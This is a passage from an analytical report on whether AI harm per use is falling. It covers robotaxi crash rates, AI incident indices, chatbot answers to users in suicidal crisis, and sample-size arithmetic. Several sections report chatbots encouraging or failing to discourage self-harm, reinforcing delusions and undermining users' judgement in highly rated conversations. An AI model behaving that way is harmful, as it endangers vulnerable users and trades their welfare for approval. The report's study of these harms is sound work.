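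They also ran PELT on both series. It found three change points in the AIID's incidents and five in the DMV's collisions, and only two dates, February 2021 and November 2024, are in both lists. This comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because few dates were possible. All the dates fall an exact multiple of five months after January 2019, so the software apparently tested only every fifth month. (The change dates in the deepfake study fit the same pattern.) That leaves 14 possible dates, and random lists of three and five would share at least two of them about 27% of the time. The DMV series may also have more change points because its numbers are larger. PELT scored each segment here by the squared distance of its values from their average, so unless both series were on the same scale, the same penalty made change points easier to add to the DMV series.

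The DMV's records and the AIID differ most clearly on Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which suspended its driverless cars in October 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the DMV's records then dropped to almost nothing, but the AIID's count rose slightly over the next six months because the press was covering the story.

The AIID is not a sample of California's collisions, however, because its self-driving incidents include crashes in other states and Teslas with a human at the wheel. Abraham and colleagues suggest that experts could learn more from the database by excluding the Teslas and reading the reports. When they did this, they identified Waymo's first collision in California, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. As they acknowledge, these are changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how safe each car was.

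### Dividing by miles

From December 2020 to November 2024, the AIID recorded 39 self-driving incidents and companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles to the DMV, which is a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. Abraham and colleagues fitted a straight line to the monthly rate, and the line fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. The p-value was 0.274, so if the true rate were flat, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time.

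Over four years, that slope adds up to a fall of about 1.1 incidents per million miles, which would be a large improvement, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 3.1 to a rise of about 0.9. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, not worsening safety, accounts for the number of incidents, and the data are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it.

The mileage is also incomplete. The highest monthly total in the DMV data is 1.05 million miles, so no twelve-month total can exceed 12.6 million. But Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove about 18.5 million miles without a driver in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, according to company figures cited in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The miles are probably missing because California has different reporting rules for testing and commercial service, a problem Lin, Guo and colleagues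 (2026) warn about in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. Since the missing miles are mostly recent, the true rate probably fell faster than the fitted line. Abraham and colleagues may well be right, but showing it would require more complete mileage and a numerator limited to the same cars and state.

### What counts as a crash

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has collected crash reports on automated vehicles from companies nationwide since 2021. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger used these reports in a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. Their 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 included duplicates. For example, General Motors and Cruise had both reported each Cruise crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents.

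About a quarter of these incidents happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as when one car scraped its underside turning into a parking lot. The three researchers read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each event to the police. They answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79.

This step was necessary because the human figures come from police reports, and drivers don't report every minor crash to the police. It also has a very large effect, as the table shows for Waymo's driverless cars over the same 50 million miles under three definitions of a crash. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

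| Which Waymo crashes count | Crashes | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crash reported to NHTSA | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those rated "yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Those rated "yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Teoh and colleagues use the middle row as their main result. The top row comes from simply dividing the raw federal count by Waymo's mileage. It is misleading because Waymo reports every contact, however minor, and human drivers don't.

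In June 2025, NHTSA raised its threshold for reporting a crash, bringing it closer to what the police require. If the new rule removed every crash that Teoh and colleagues rated "no", the federal count would drop by 78% even if no car became safer. An analyst running a change-point search on the raw count could easily mistake the rule change for a sudden improvement in the cars.

A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with human drivers' crashed vehicles per mile, not their crashes per mile. American drivers had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. According to Waymo's safety data page, *Safety Impact*, that is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using crashes per mile would make a fleet that crashes exactly as often as human drivers look nearly twice as dangerous.

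### How Waymo compares with human drivers

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have on surface streets, whoever was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Its method comes from peer-reviewed work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

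| Study and outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Waymo, airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Waymo, any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| IIHS, any injury or death | 14 | 74 | 81% | 68% to 89% |
| IIHS, all crashes worth reporting | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60% to 75% |

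The counts in the Waymo rows are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming that crashes are independent and the human rate is exactly right. Chance clearly can't explain reductions this large. The serious-injury figure is the least certain because it depends on three crashes. Waymo uses police reports to identify serious-injury crashes and marks a crash as "unknown" when it can't get a report. If three more crashes were serious, the reduction would be 90%.

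The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 human drivers would have had. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. Careful driving can prevent a car from hitting the vehicle ahead more easily than it can prevent the car from being hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often, though the second difference isn't quite statistically significant.

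### Is the human benchmark fair?

The main uncertainty is in the crash rate for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study uses 1.27. The two benchmarks are much closer for Phoenix (1.95 and 1.33) and Los Angeles (2.49 and 1.73).

A correction for unreported crashes explains nearly all of the gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward by almost half, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues does not. The larger difference in San Francisco probably comes from geography. The IIHS study averages over the whole urban area, including suburbs. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes per mile.

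Waymo's approach makes more sense in principle, because a taxi service that works downtown should be compared with people who drive downtown. But the estimated benefit then depends on the company's model of where crashes happen. With the IIHS rate for San Francisco and the same correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's 90% reduction there would shrink to about 64%, which is still large.

Other objections turn out to matter less:

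- Newer cars are safer than old ones, whoever drives them. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.
- Robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. This lowers the injury figures, but airbags in a Waymo fire whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large.
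- The cities have different weights in the two groups. Los Angeles, for example, has a much larger share of the human miles than of Waymo's. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage changes the IIHS study's overall reduction only from 68% to 67%.

The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Replacing typical drivers with Waymo's cars reduces crashes if the cars beat that average, but they may not outperform a sober and attentive driver.

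### How independent the evidence is

Three groups with different interests have studied Waymo's crashes, and all three found large reductions. Their methods have different weaknesses. Waymo adjusts the human data for unreported crashes. Swiss Re, a reinsurer working with Waymo, relies on insurance claims. Teoh and colleagues, at a research institute funded by insurers, judge the seriousness of Waymo's crashes from written descriptions. Anyone can check Waymo's crash list against the federal reports because the company publishes the report numbers.

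The mileage is harder to check because no federal rule requires companies to report it, so Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's own figures. Lin and colleagues describe a general tension in which the operator of an AI system usually has the best data on its use but also an interest in the result.

Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage to compare crash rates. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that were worth reporting or might have been, but Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate a rate without its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across every company that reports to NHTSA. If automation prevents intersection crashes especially well, they should make up a smaller share of the crashes that remain. The mix is consistent with the pattern in Waymo's data, but it can't show whether the total number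 of crashes is high or low.

David Harkey, the IIHS's president, summed up the findings in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) as safety "on a limited scale." The IIHS study covers four cities and no freeways, and Waymo's comparison includes little or no driving in snow.

### Are the cars getting safer?

Waymo pools all its miles since the service began, which makes the comparison with human drivers more precise. But a low pooled crash rate doesn't show whether the rate is rising or falling.

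In the IIHS study, Waymo had 16 crashes serious enough to report in about 9 million miles in 2023 and 47 in about 40 million miles in 2024. The rate fell by a third, from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles, but the likelihood-ratio statistic is 1.7, well below the 3.84 usually required for significance at the 5% level. Tens of millions of miles were therefore not enough to confirm a fall of that size.

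The answer is clearer over a longer record. An example on Waymo's site gives an earlier total of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. By June 2026 the total was 80 in 271.3 million miles, so 46 of the crashes happened in the 200.2 million miles since the earlier count.

| Waymo's driverless miles | Airbag crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| First 71.1 million | 34 | 0.48 |
| Next 200.2 million | 46 | 0.23 |

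The rate halved, and the likelihood-ratio statistic is 9.9. If the counts varied twice as much as independent crashes would, the statistic would still be about 5. The human benchmark hardly changed, from 1.65 to 1.61, so a move to easier streets probably doesn't explain the drop. Nobody chose the dividing line by searching for a drop.

One serious doubt is that Waymo sometimes revises its method, and it now leaves out crashes in which its own car was parked or wasn't touched. If the earlier total included such crashes, the real fall was smaller. Recounting both periods from the published crash list under one rule would settle this. Even without that recount, the comparison is better evidence of improvement over time than any news-based database offers, though it required data from 80 crashes and 271 million miles.

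### Too few deaths to compare

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths statistically, so it counts them together with serious injuries. The IIHS study found no fatal Waymo crashes through 2024. Human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have had 1.1 in Waymo's 50 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance.

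At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. That is almost enough to distinguish a very good record from the human one, but one or two deaths more or less would change the conclusion. The evidence on Waymo is therefore strongest for crashes that deploy an airbag or cause a minor injury, and weakest for fatal crashes, which are rare but matter most.

It also provides little evidence about failures that many cars share, such as a faulty software update sent to the whole fleet, because the intervals above treat each crash as independent.

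### Reporting duties for other AI systems

Few developers of other AI systems have to report incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws requiring reports of AI incidents in general. The deadlines below are from the laws as enacted.

| Law | Who must report | What | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for the most disruptive cases | No duty to publish |
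| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Reports stay confidential; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | A handful of frontier AI developers | Much the same as California | 72 hours | No duty to publish |

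The EU's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by more than a year.

The American laws will probably produce too few reports to reveal a trend. If a state received four reports one year and one the next, the likelihood-ratio statistic would be 1.9, so a drop of three-quarters would be consistent with no change in the underlying rate. The reports could still be very useful for investigating individual failures, and a single report of a catastrophe would provide information about severity that years of minor incidents couldn't.

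The EU should receive many more reports, because its law covers many more systems. But reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, reports on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office, and nobody is required to combine them. Mengesha and colleagues add that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. Separate provisions require providers to monitor their systems after release, but don't specify how to analyse the data.

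Better forms would help regulators count incidents separately for each version of a system. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a template for incident reports that asks for the system's name, version and release date, how people were using it, and who was affected. But reports filed after failures can't be used to measure exposure, because they leave out all the times the system worked. That requires regular reports of total use, including from companies with no incidents.

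Companies have had to file federal crash reports since 2021 or face enforcement, but the reports can't yield a crash rate for any company that keeps its mileage private. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and location, keep one main record per crash, use the same injury scale as the police, and stop companies from redacting entire descriptions. For other AI systems, lawmakers could require similar usage figures from the start, such as the number of conversations or completed tasks per month for each product. Voluntary reporting would bias the record, because a company with a poor safety rate has little reason to publish the figure needed to calculate it.

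## Estimates of harm per use for chatbots and other general AI systems

No chatbot developer publishes a record like Waymo's, which gives both total mileage and a list of crashes. Researchers have therefore estimated harm per use from what companies, courts and newspapers make public. In two analyses from 2026, researchers concluded that harm per use is falling. One analysis covers general AI systems of every kind, and the other covers only chatbots' poor answers to people thinking about suicide or self-harm.

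### Incidents up nearly fourfold, use up nineteenfold

The broader estimate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and appears in Trout and colleagues' insurance report. AIUC wanted a measure like road deaths per mile driven, but the available counts of incidents and use were too mismatched to give a rate. It instead built an index of each, set both to 1 in 2023, and compared their growth. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

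Each index is an average of several series:

| Incidents | Use |
|---|---|
| AIID incidents involving generative AI | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
| OpenAI's content removals, complaints received under EU law, and reports to the US child-protection centre NCMEC | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic's account bans and reports to NCMEC | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
| Lawsuits about generative AI | Tokens (fragments of text) that models process |
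| | Companies' spending on access to models, counted twice |

The incident index mixes very different things, including lawsuits, which are allegations, and account bans, which may have prevented harm. If Anthropic gets better at catching abusers, the index rises even though the company's product has become safer. The search for lawsuits also picked up copyright disputes over training data, which can arise regardless of how much people use a model.

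AIUC has a commercial interest in the result. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had raised $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. Such a company has a good market if AI fails less often but can cause larger losses. But AIUC publishes its method and its doubts, and at least one of its choices worked against its conclusion. It left out a mass removal of shared ChatGPT links, which made up over 80% of the content OpenAI removed on its own initiative in 2024. Including that removal would have made incidents appear to grow more slowly in 2025.

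### How much the index depends on its ingredients

AIUC recalculated the result with each series left out in turn. These are the most extreme results for each index:

| Series left out | Incident index | Usage index | Ratio, compared with 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.77 | 19.26 | 19.6% |
| OpenAI's reports | 2.54 | 19.26 | 13.2% |
| AIID incidents | 5.94 | 19.26 | 30.9% |
| Gemini users | 3.77 | 15.13 | 24.9% |
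| ChatGPT users | 3.77 | 33.58 | 11.2% |

The ratio falls in every case. It also falls in 35 of the 36 versions that leave out two series. The exception removes both the AIID and the lawsuits, which leaves only company reports to measure incidents. The incident index then jumps to 145.8, because the companies published so little for 2023.

Missing data seem to affect the other results too. Removing one of four series from a simple average of 3.77 could raise it to at most 5.03, if that series had fallen to zero, but AIUC reports 5.94. The 33.58 for usage is also too high for a simple average. Both discrepancies probably come from how the index handles series that start in 2024, so the exact size of the fall depends partly on that choice.

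The choice of comparison matters even more. Companies' spending on access to models grew 25-fold. Per dollar of that spending, AIID incidents fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level and lawsuits to 12.1%. But the only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12% in a year, compared with an average of 56% a year for AIUC's main ratio. OpenAI may have become better at detecting violations, in which case the true rate fell by more than 12%.

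Even a perfect usage index wouldn't correct for changes in the share of incidents that get recorded. If that share had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, the ratio would have dropped by 80% with no improvement in safety. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AIID is missing a growing share of incidents as AI failures become routine and less newsworthy.

They describe the result as directional and acknowledge that three yearly points can't establish a statistically significant trend. They also note that the ratio doesn't measure the absolute level of risk or the distribution of losses. The direction is plausible, since usage growth would have to be overstated about fivefold to cancel the fall, but the 80% figure is much less reliable.

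### Poor answers about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues avoid the mixture of harms by asking one narrow question. Among US conversations in which users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many does the chatbot encourage those thoughts or fail to discourage them? They then compare the trend in these poor responses with the trend in relevant conversations, and assign the pair to one of four classes:

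| | Use growing | Use shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is too uncertain, the question is unclassifiable. Total harm can rise even when the classification is "mitigating", because use may grow faster than harm per use declines.

The incident databases contain too few cases to answer the question, and composite entries distort their totals. Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their estimate from usage figures and OpenAI's published data:

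1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were American.
2. Dividing by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots gives the weekly US users of all chatbots, which rose from 34 million to 243 million over those two years.
3. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every chatbot, this gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
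4. The researchers assume that 60% of responses were poor until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after OpenAI released GPT-5, and 8% from October, after it updated the model. This gives 2.4 million poor responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Poor responses therefore rose by two-thirds, but their share of relevant conversations fell from 60% to 33%. The class is "mitigating".

The yearly totals don't show how the number of poor responses changed within 2025. If the number of users grew in a straight line that year, poor responses peaked at about 650,000 in July and dropped to about 130,000 in December. That is roughly the number in January 2024, when chatbots had a seventh as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

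### What the 58.6% means

Mengesha and colleagues give "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. To get these weights, they guessed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew many random values within roughly those ranges.

With these inputs, harm per use falls in about 82% of the draws, rises in 14% and barely changes in the rest. The method subtracts the 14% from the 82% to get a total weight of about 69% for the four classes. It splits this weight between "mitigating" and "escalating" in proportion to their shares of the draws, and assigns the remaining 31% or so to "unclassifiable". The 58.6% is a deliberately cautious score, not the probability that harm per use fell.

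The weight on "mitigating" also depends heavily on the guessed error ranges. It would drop to about 39% if the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of three instead of two.

### How much depends on OpenAI's figures

Almost all the sourced figures in the calculation cancel out when harm is divided by exposure, because the number of Americans, ChatGPT's market share and the 0.15% affect both equally. The 60% for 2024 is just the assumed rate of poor responses. The 33% for 2025 is an average of the three assumed rates, with more weight on the later months because more people were using chatbots by then. If use had not grown during 2025, the average would be 40%.

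The three rates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million poor responses are therefore probably far too high. The fall from 60% to 33% could still be right if ordinary conversations improved as much as the difficult ones.

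However, OpenAI's own measures of improvement vary. In its automated test of self-harm conversations, the share of unsatisfactory answers fell by 61%, from 23% for the August version of GPT-5 to 9% for the October version. OpenAI estimated that such answers fell by 65% in real traffic. Two other self-harm tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) show reductions of only 44% and 47% between the same versions.

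The comparison with GPT-4o, the earlier default model, matters most because the 60% figure comes from that model. A fall from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction, but clinicians who compared 630 answers to difficult self-harm conversations found only 52% fewer undesirable answers from the October model than from GPT-4o.

The assumed improvement in August is also doubtful. *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* (Booth, 2025) reported that, in a test, GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts, compared with 52 for GPT-4o. Futurism identifies the testers as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. With so few prompts, the difference could be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that poor responses had fallen by two-thirds.

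Applying one company's figures to the whole market adds another uncertainty. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tested models in simulated mental health crises. GPT-5 improved the situation in 87% of its responses on average, and Google's smaller Gemma 3 in 57%. Other chatbots may not have improved when ChatGPT did, and their share of use was growing.

The table below repeats the calculation under different assumptions. Every row assumes straight-line growth in users during 2025 and uses the original error ranges. The second and fourth rows assume that other chatbots made up 37% of use after July and still gave poor responses 60% of the time. The last two rows use the clinicians' figure of a 52% reduction for the October model and assume that the August model was no better than GPT-4o.

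| Assumption | Poor responses in 2025 | Weight on "mitigating" |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 33% | 59% |
| Other chatbots did not improve | 43% | 31% |
| Clinicians' figure, no improvement in August | 49% | 18% |
| Both | 53% | 10% |

The rate still falls from 60% in every row, but under the less favourable assumptions the fall is too small for the method to distinguish from no change.

### Tests by other researchers

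Outside tests suggest that chatbots have improved since GPT-4o, but not steadily. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected chat histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. They gave each model a real conversation up to a certain message, had it write the next reply, and had another model grade it.

GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63% of the relevant replies, compared with 13% for the much older GPT-4 Turbo. The rate of behaviour linked to delusions rose from 32% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for GPT-4o, then fell to 16% for GPT-5.4.

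These comparisons are fairer than comparing new models with the chatbots' original replies. Moore and colleagues selected conversations that had gone badly, so almost any second attempt would look better. When they ran GPT-4o again, its rate of delusion-linked behaviour was 50%, compared with 86% for the original replies, most of which are known to be from GPT-4o.

Adding 350 earlier messages to a test conversation raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30% to 41%. If distressed users have longer conversations than those in the tests, the tests will understate the failure rate in real use. A shift towards longer conversations could also raise harm per conversation even if the model stayed the same.

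Newer models don't always do better on short prompts either. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) repeated the Center for Countering Digital Hate's method and found harmful answers to 12% of self-harm prompts for GPT-5, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, a month in which Mengesha and colleagues assume that only 8% of responses were poor. Four of the six researchers behind *Beyond Simulations* work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a competing mental health chatbot. The team tested OpenAI's models without ChatGPT's extra safeguards, so ChatGPT users may have received better answers.

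Their study of Ash shows a more direct way to measure harm per use. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen real conversations without knowing how the software had rated them. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash gave crisis resources in all six. Six conversations are too few to measure a failure rate, but a larger random sample would avoid relying on difficult test cases or news coverage.

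Harm per use may also be rising for some problems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might undermine users' own judgement, for example by confirming beliefs that others were persecuting them. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but conversations with the potential for such harm became more common over time. Users rated these conversations more highly, so a developer that relied on user ratings could miss the problem or make it worse.

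### Harms with no usable estimate

Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on four other harms. They classed self-driving crashes as "mitigating", based on crashes per mile, and found the other three unclassifiable:

- **AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms.** Recorded breaches at firms known to be large fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The size of most of the affected firms was unknown, and nobody counts all the failed attacks.
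- **Wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors.** The American Civil Liberties Union documented two cases in 2024, but most searches are by state and local police, and nobody adds up how many they run.
- **Deepfake investment scams.** Complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The FBI counted complaints that mentioned AI only in the second year, and no one knows how many people saw a deepfake scam without falling for it.

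Harm per attempt is especially hard to estimate for deliberate misuse, because criminals have no reason to report how many people they tried to deceive. An improvement in chatbots' answers about self-harm is weak evidence about whether scams or cyberattacks are becoming less harmful.

### When a lower rate means more harm

Both estimates of falling harm per use count events without measuring their severity. AIUC's index gives a minor lawsuit the same weight as one over a death, and Mengesha and colleagues count a vague answer the same as one that contributes to a suicide. If severe incidents become more common relative to mild ones, the incident rate can fall while expected harm rises.

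In this invented example, the incident rate falls by 80%, as in AIUC's index, but the tail of the size distribution becomes heavier. Incident sizes follow a power law above a threshold of 1, which could stand for $1 million. As before, the mean severity is ζ/(ζ − 1).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million uses | 10 | 2 |
| Tail exponent ζ | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Mean severity | 2 | 11 |
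| Expected harm per million uses | 20 | 22 |

Expected harm per use rises by 10%. The change would be hard to notice from typical incidents, because median severity rises only from 1.4 to 1.9. But incidents with severity above 1,000 become about 100 times more common per use, even though the overall incident rate falls.

Nobody has shown that the tail of AI losses has changed in this way, and the result is sensitive to the exponent. If the exponent fell only to 1.2, expected harm per use would drop by 40%. Incidents above 1,000 account for half of the new mean, so if no incident could exceed 1,000, expected harm per use would fall by about 45% instead of rising by 10%. We can't tell from a lower incident rate which of these cases applies.

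## How many observations a claim of improvement needs

A claim that incidents have become rarer and a claim that they have become milder need very different amounts of data. The calculations below use a common research standard, with a 5% chance of reporting a change, in either direction, when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size (80% statistical power).

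### A fall in the incident rate

Suppose two periods have equal exposure and incidents are independent. If the rate hasn't changed, each incident is equally likely to fall in either period. If the rate halved in the second period, only a third of the incidents should fall there. Detecting the improvement therefore means distinguishing a probability of one half from a probability of one third. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009) traces this approach to a 1940 test by Przyborowski and Wilenski.

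Let r be the new rate divided by the old one. The second period's expected share of incidents is p = r/(1 + r), and the total number of incidents needed is

**n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (0.5 − p)²**

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% error rate and the 0.84 to the 80% power. If the rate halves, p is 1/3 and n is 68, which means about 45 incidents before the change and 23 after it.

| Fall in the rate | Incidents needed across both periods |
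|---|---|
| 80% | 15 |
| 50% | 68 |
| One third | 190 |
| 20% | 630 |
| 10% | 2,800 |

Smaller improvements take more data to confirm, and confirming a 10% fall takes more than four times as much as confirming a 20% fall. The same arithmetic underlies Clauset's estimate that the postwar lull in large wars would have to last about another century to count as evidence of a change.

When the periods have unequal exposure, the second period's share of total exposure replaces the 0.5. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, and its cars drove more than four times as many miles in the second year. With that split in miles, confirming a fall of that size would take about 270 crashes, and the study had 63.

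Comparing a system with a known benchmark takes less data because only the system's rate is uncertain. To show that a system has half the benchmark rate, an analyst needs enough exposure to expect about 25 incidents at the benchmark rate and 12 or 13 at half that rate.

### Incidents that come in clusters

These figures assume independent incidents. If the counts have twice the variance of independent events, the number of incidents needed doubles, to about 136 for a halved rate and 1,260 for a 20% fall.

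Researchers often discover the extra variation too late. *Temperature-controlled Laminar Airflow (TLA) in symptomatic severe asthma* describes a trial whose planners assumed that asthma attacks were independent and calculated that they needed at least 222 patients. The overdispersion factor turned out to be 2.3, and allowing for it would have required more than 444 patients.

A larger database doesn't always solve this problem. Cundill and Alexander (2015), in *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions*, give a formula for counts that vary between units, such as patients or months. In their formula, the uncertainty from each unit is proportional to

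**1/μ + 1/k**

where μ is the average count per unit and k is smaller when the units differ more. More incidents per unit reduce the first term but not the second. In their example of a hookworm vaccine trial, the count is the number of parasite eggs on a microscope slide. Detecting a 30% reduction with 90% power takes 505 people in each group, who would have about 61,000 eggs on their slides. If the eggs were independent events, about 330 would be enough.

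For AI incidents, the unit of observation might be a month. Suppose the underlying monthly rate typically varies by about 70% around its average, perhaps because of faulty updates or waves of copycat scams. Detecting that the rate has halved would then take at least 16 months of data before the change and 16 after it, even if the database records thousands of incidents every month.

### Periods without any incident

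When a system has had no incidents, analysts can use the rule of three. If the chance of an incident in each use is p, the chance of none in n uses is about e^(−pn), which is 5% when pn is 3. An analyst who sees no incidents in n uses can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. A chatbot that completes 30,000 conversations without a serious failure probably fails in fewer than one in 10,000. This is a one-sided limit, and the stricter two-sided standard uses 3.7 instead of 3.

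Under the rule, ten years without a catastrophe give little reassurance, because they are compatible with a rate of up to 0.3 a year, or about one every three years, even if exposure stayed constant.

A period without incidents can also be compared with an earlier one. If six incidents are followed by none over the same amount of use, the two-sided p-value is 3%. With five incidents, it is 6%, above the usual 5% threshold.

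All of this assumes that somebody would have reported an incident. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city with no reported burglaries. The lack of reports is much stronger evidence that burglaries are rare if 99% of residents answered the survey than if 10% did. If only one incident in 20 enters a database, the upper limit on the true rate is 60/n instead of 3/n.

### Miles needed to compare death rates

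Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the American traffic death rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least that safe. They estimated that 100 test cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

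Fleets that have some fatal crashes need far more. To show that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate really is safer, Kalra and Paddock use

**miles = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²**

where λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ₁ is the fleet's. The answer is about 11 billion miles, which would take the test fleet roughly 500 years. They expect about 99 deaths over that distance. For a 5% improvement, the answer is 215 billion miles. Their 1.645 is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would raise the 11 billion to about 14 billion.

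They also warn that the benchmark changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet that took decades to complete the test could beat an outdated standard.

These distances are for modest improvements. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes such estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. An exact calculation matters most for very safe fleets. A fleet with 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers could show the difference after driving the distance in which human drivers would have about seven fatal crashes. At the human rate in the IIHS study, that is about 330 million miles. Waymo had driven 271 million by June 2026, so it could soon have enough miles to show a very large reduction in fatal crashes, but it is far from having enough to show a small one.

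Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars' safety by test-driving them before release. This is still true for deaths. Waymo accumulated its mileage by putting its cars into service first.

### A change in severity

To show that the tail has become lighter, an analyst has to compare tail exponents. For a power law, the logarithm of each event's size divided by the threshold has an exponential distribution with mean 1/ζ. Cundill and Alexander's method covers the exponential distribution as a special case, and it gives

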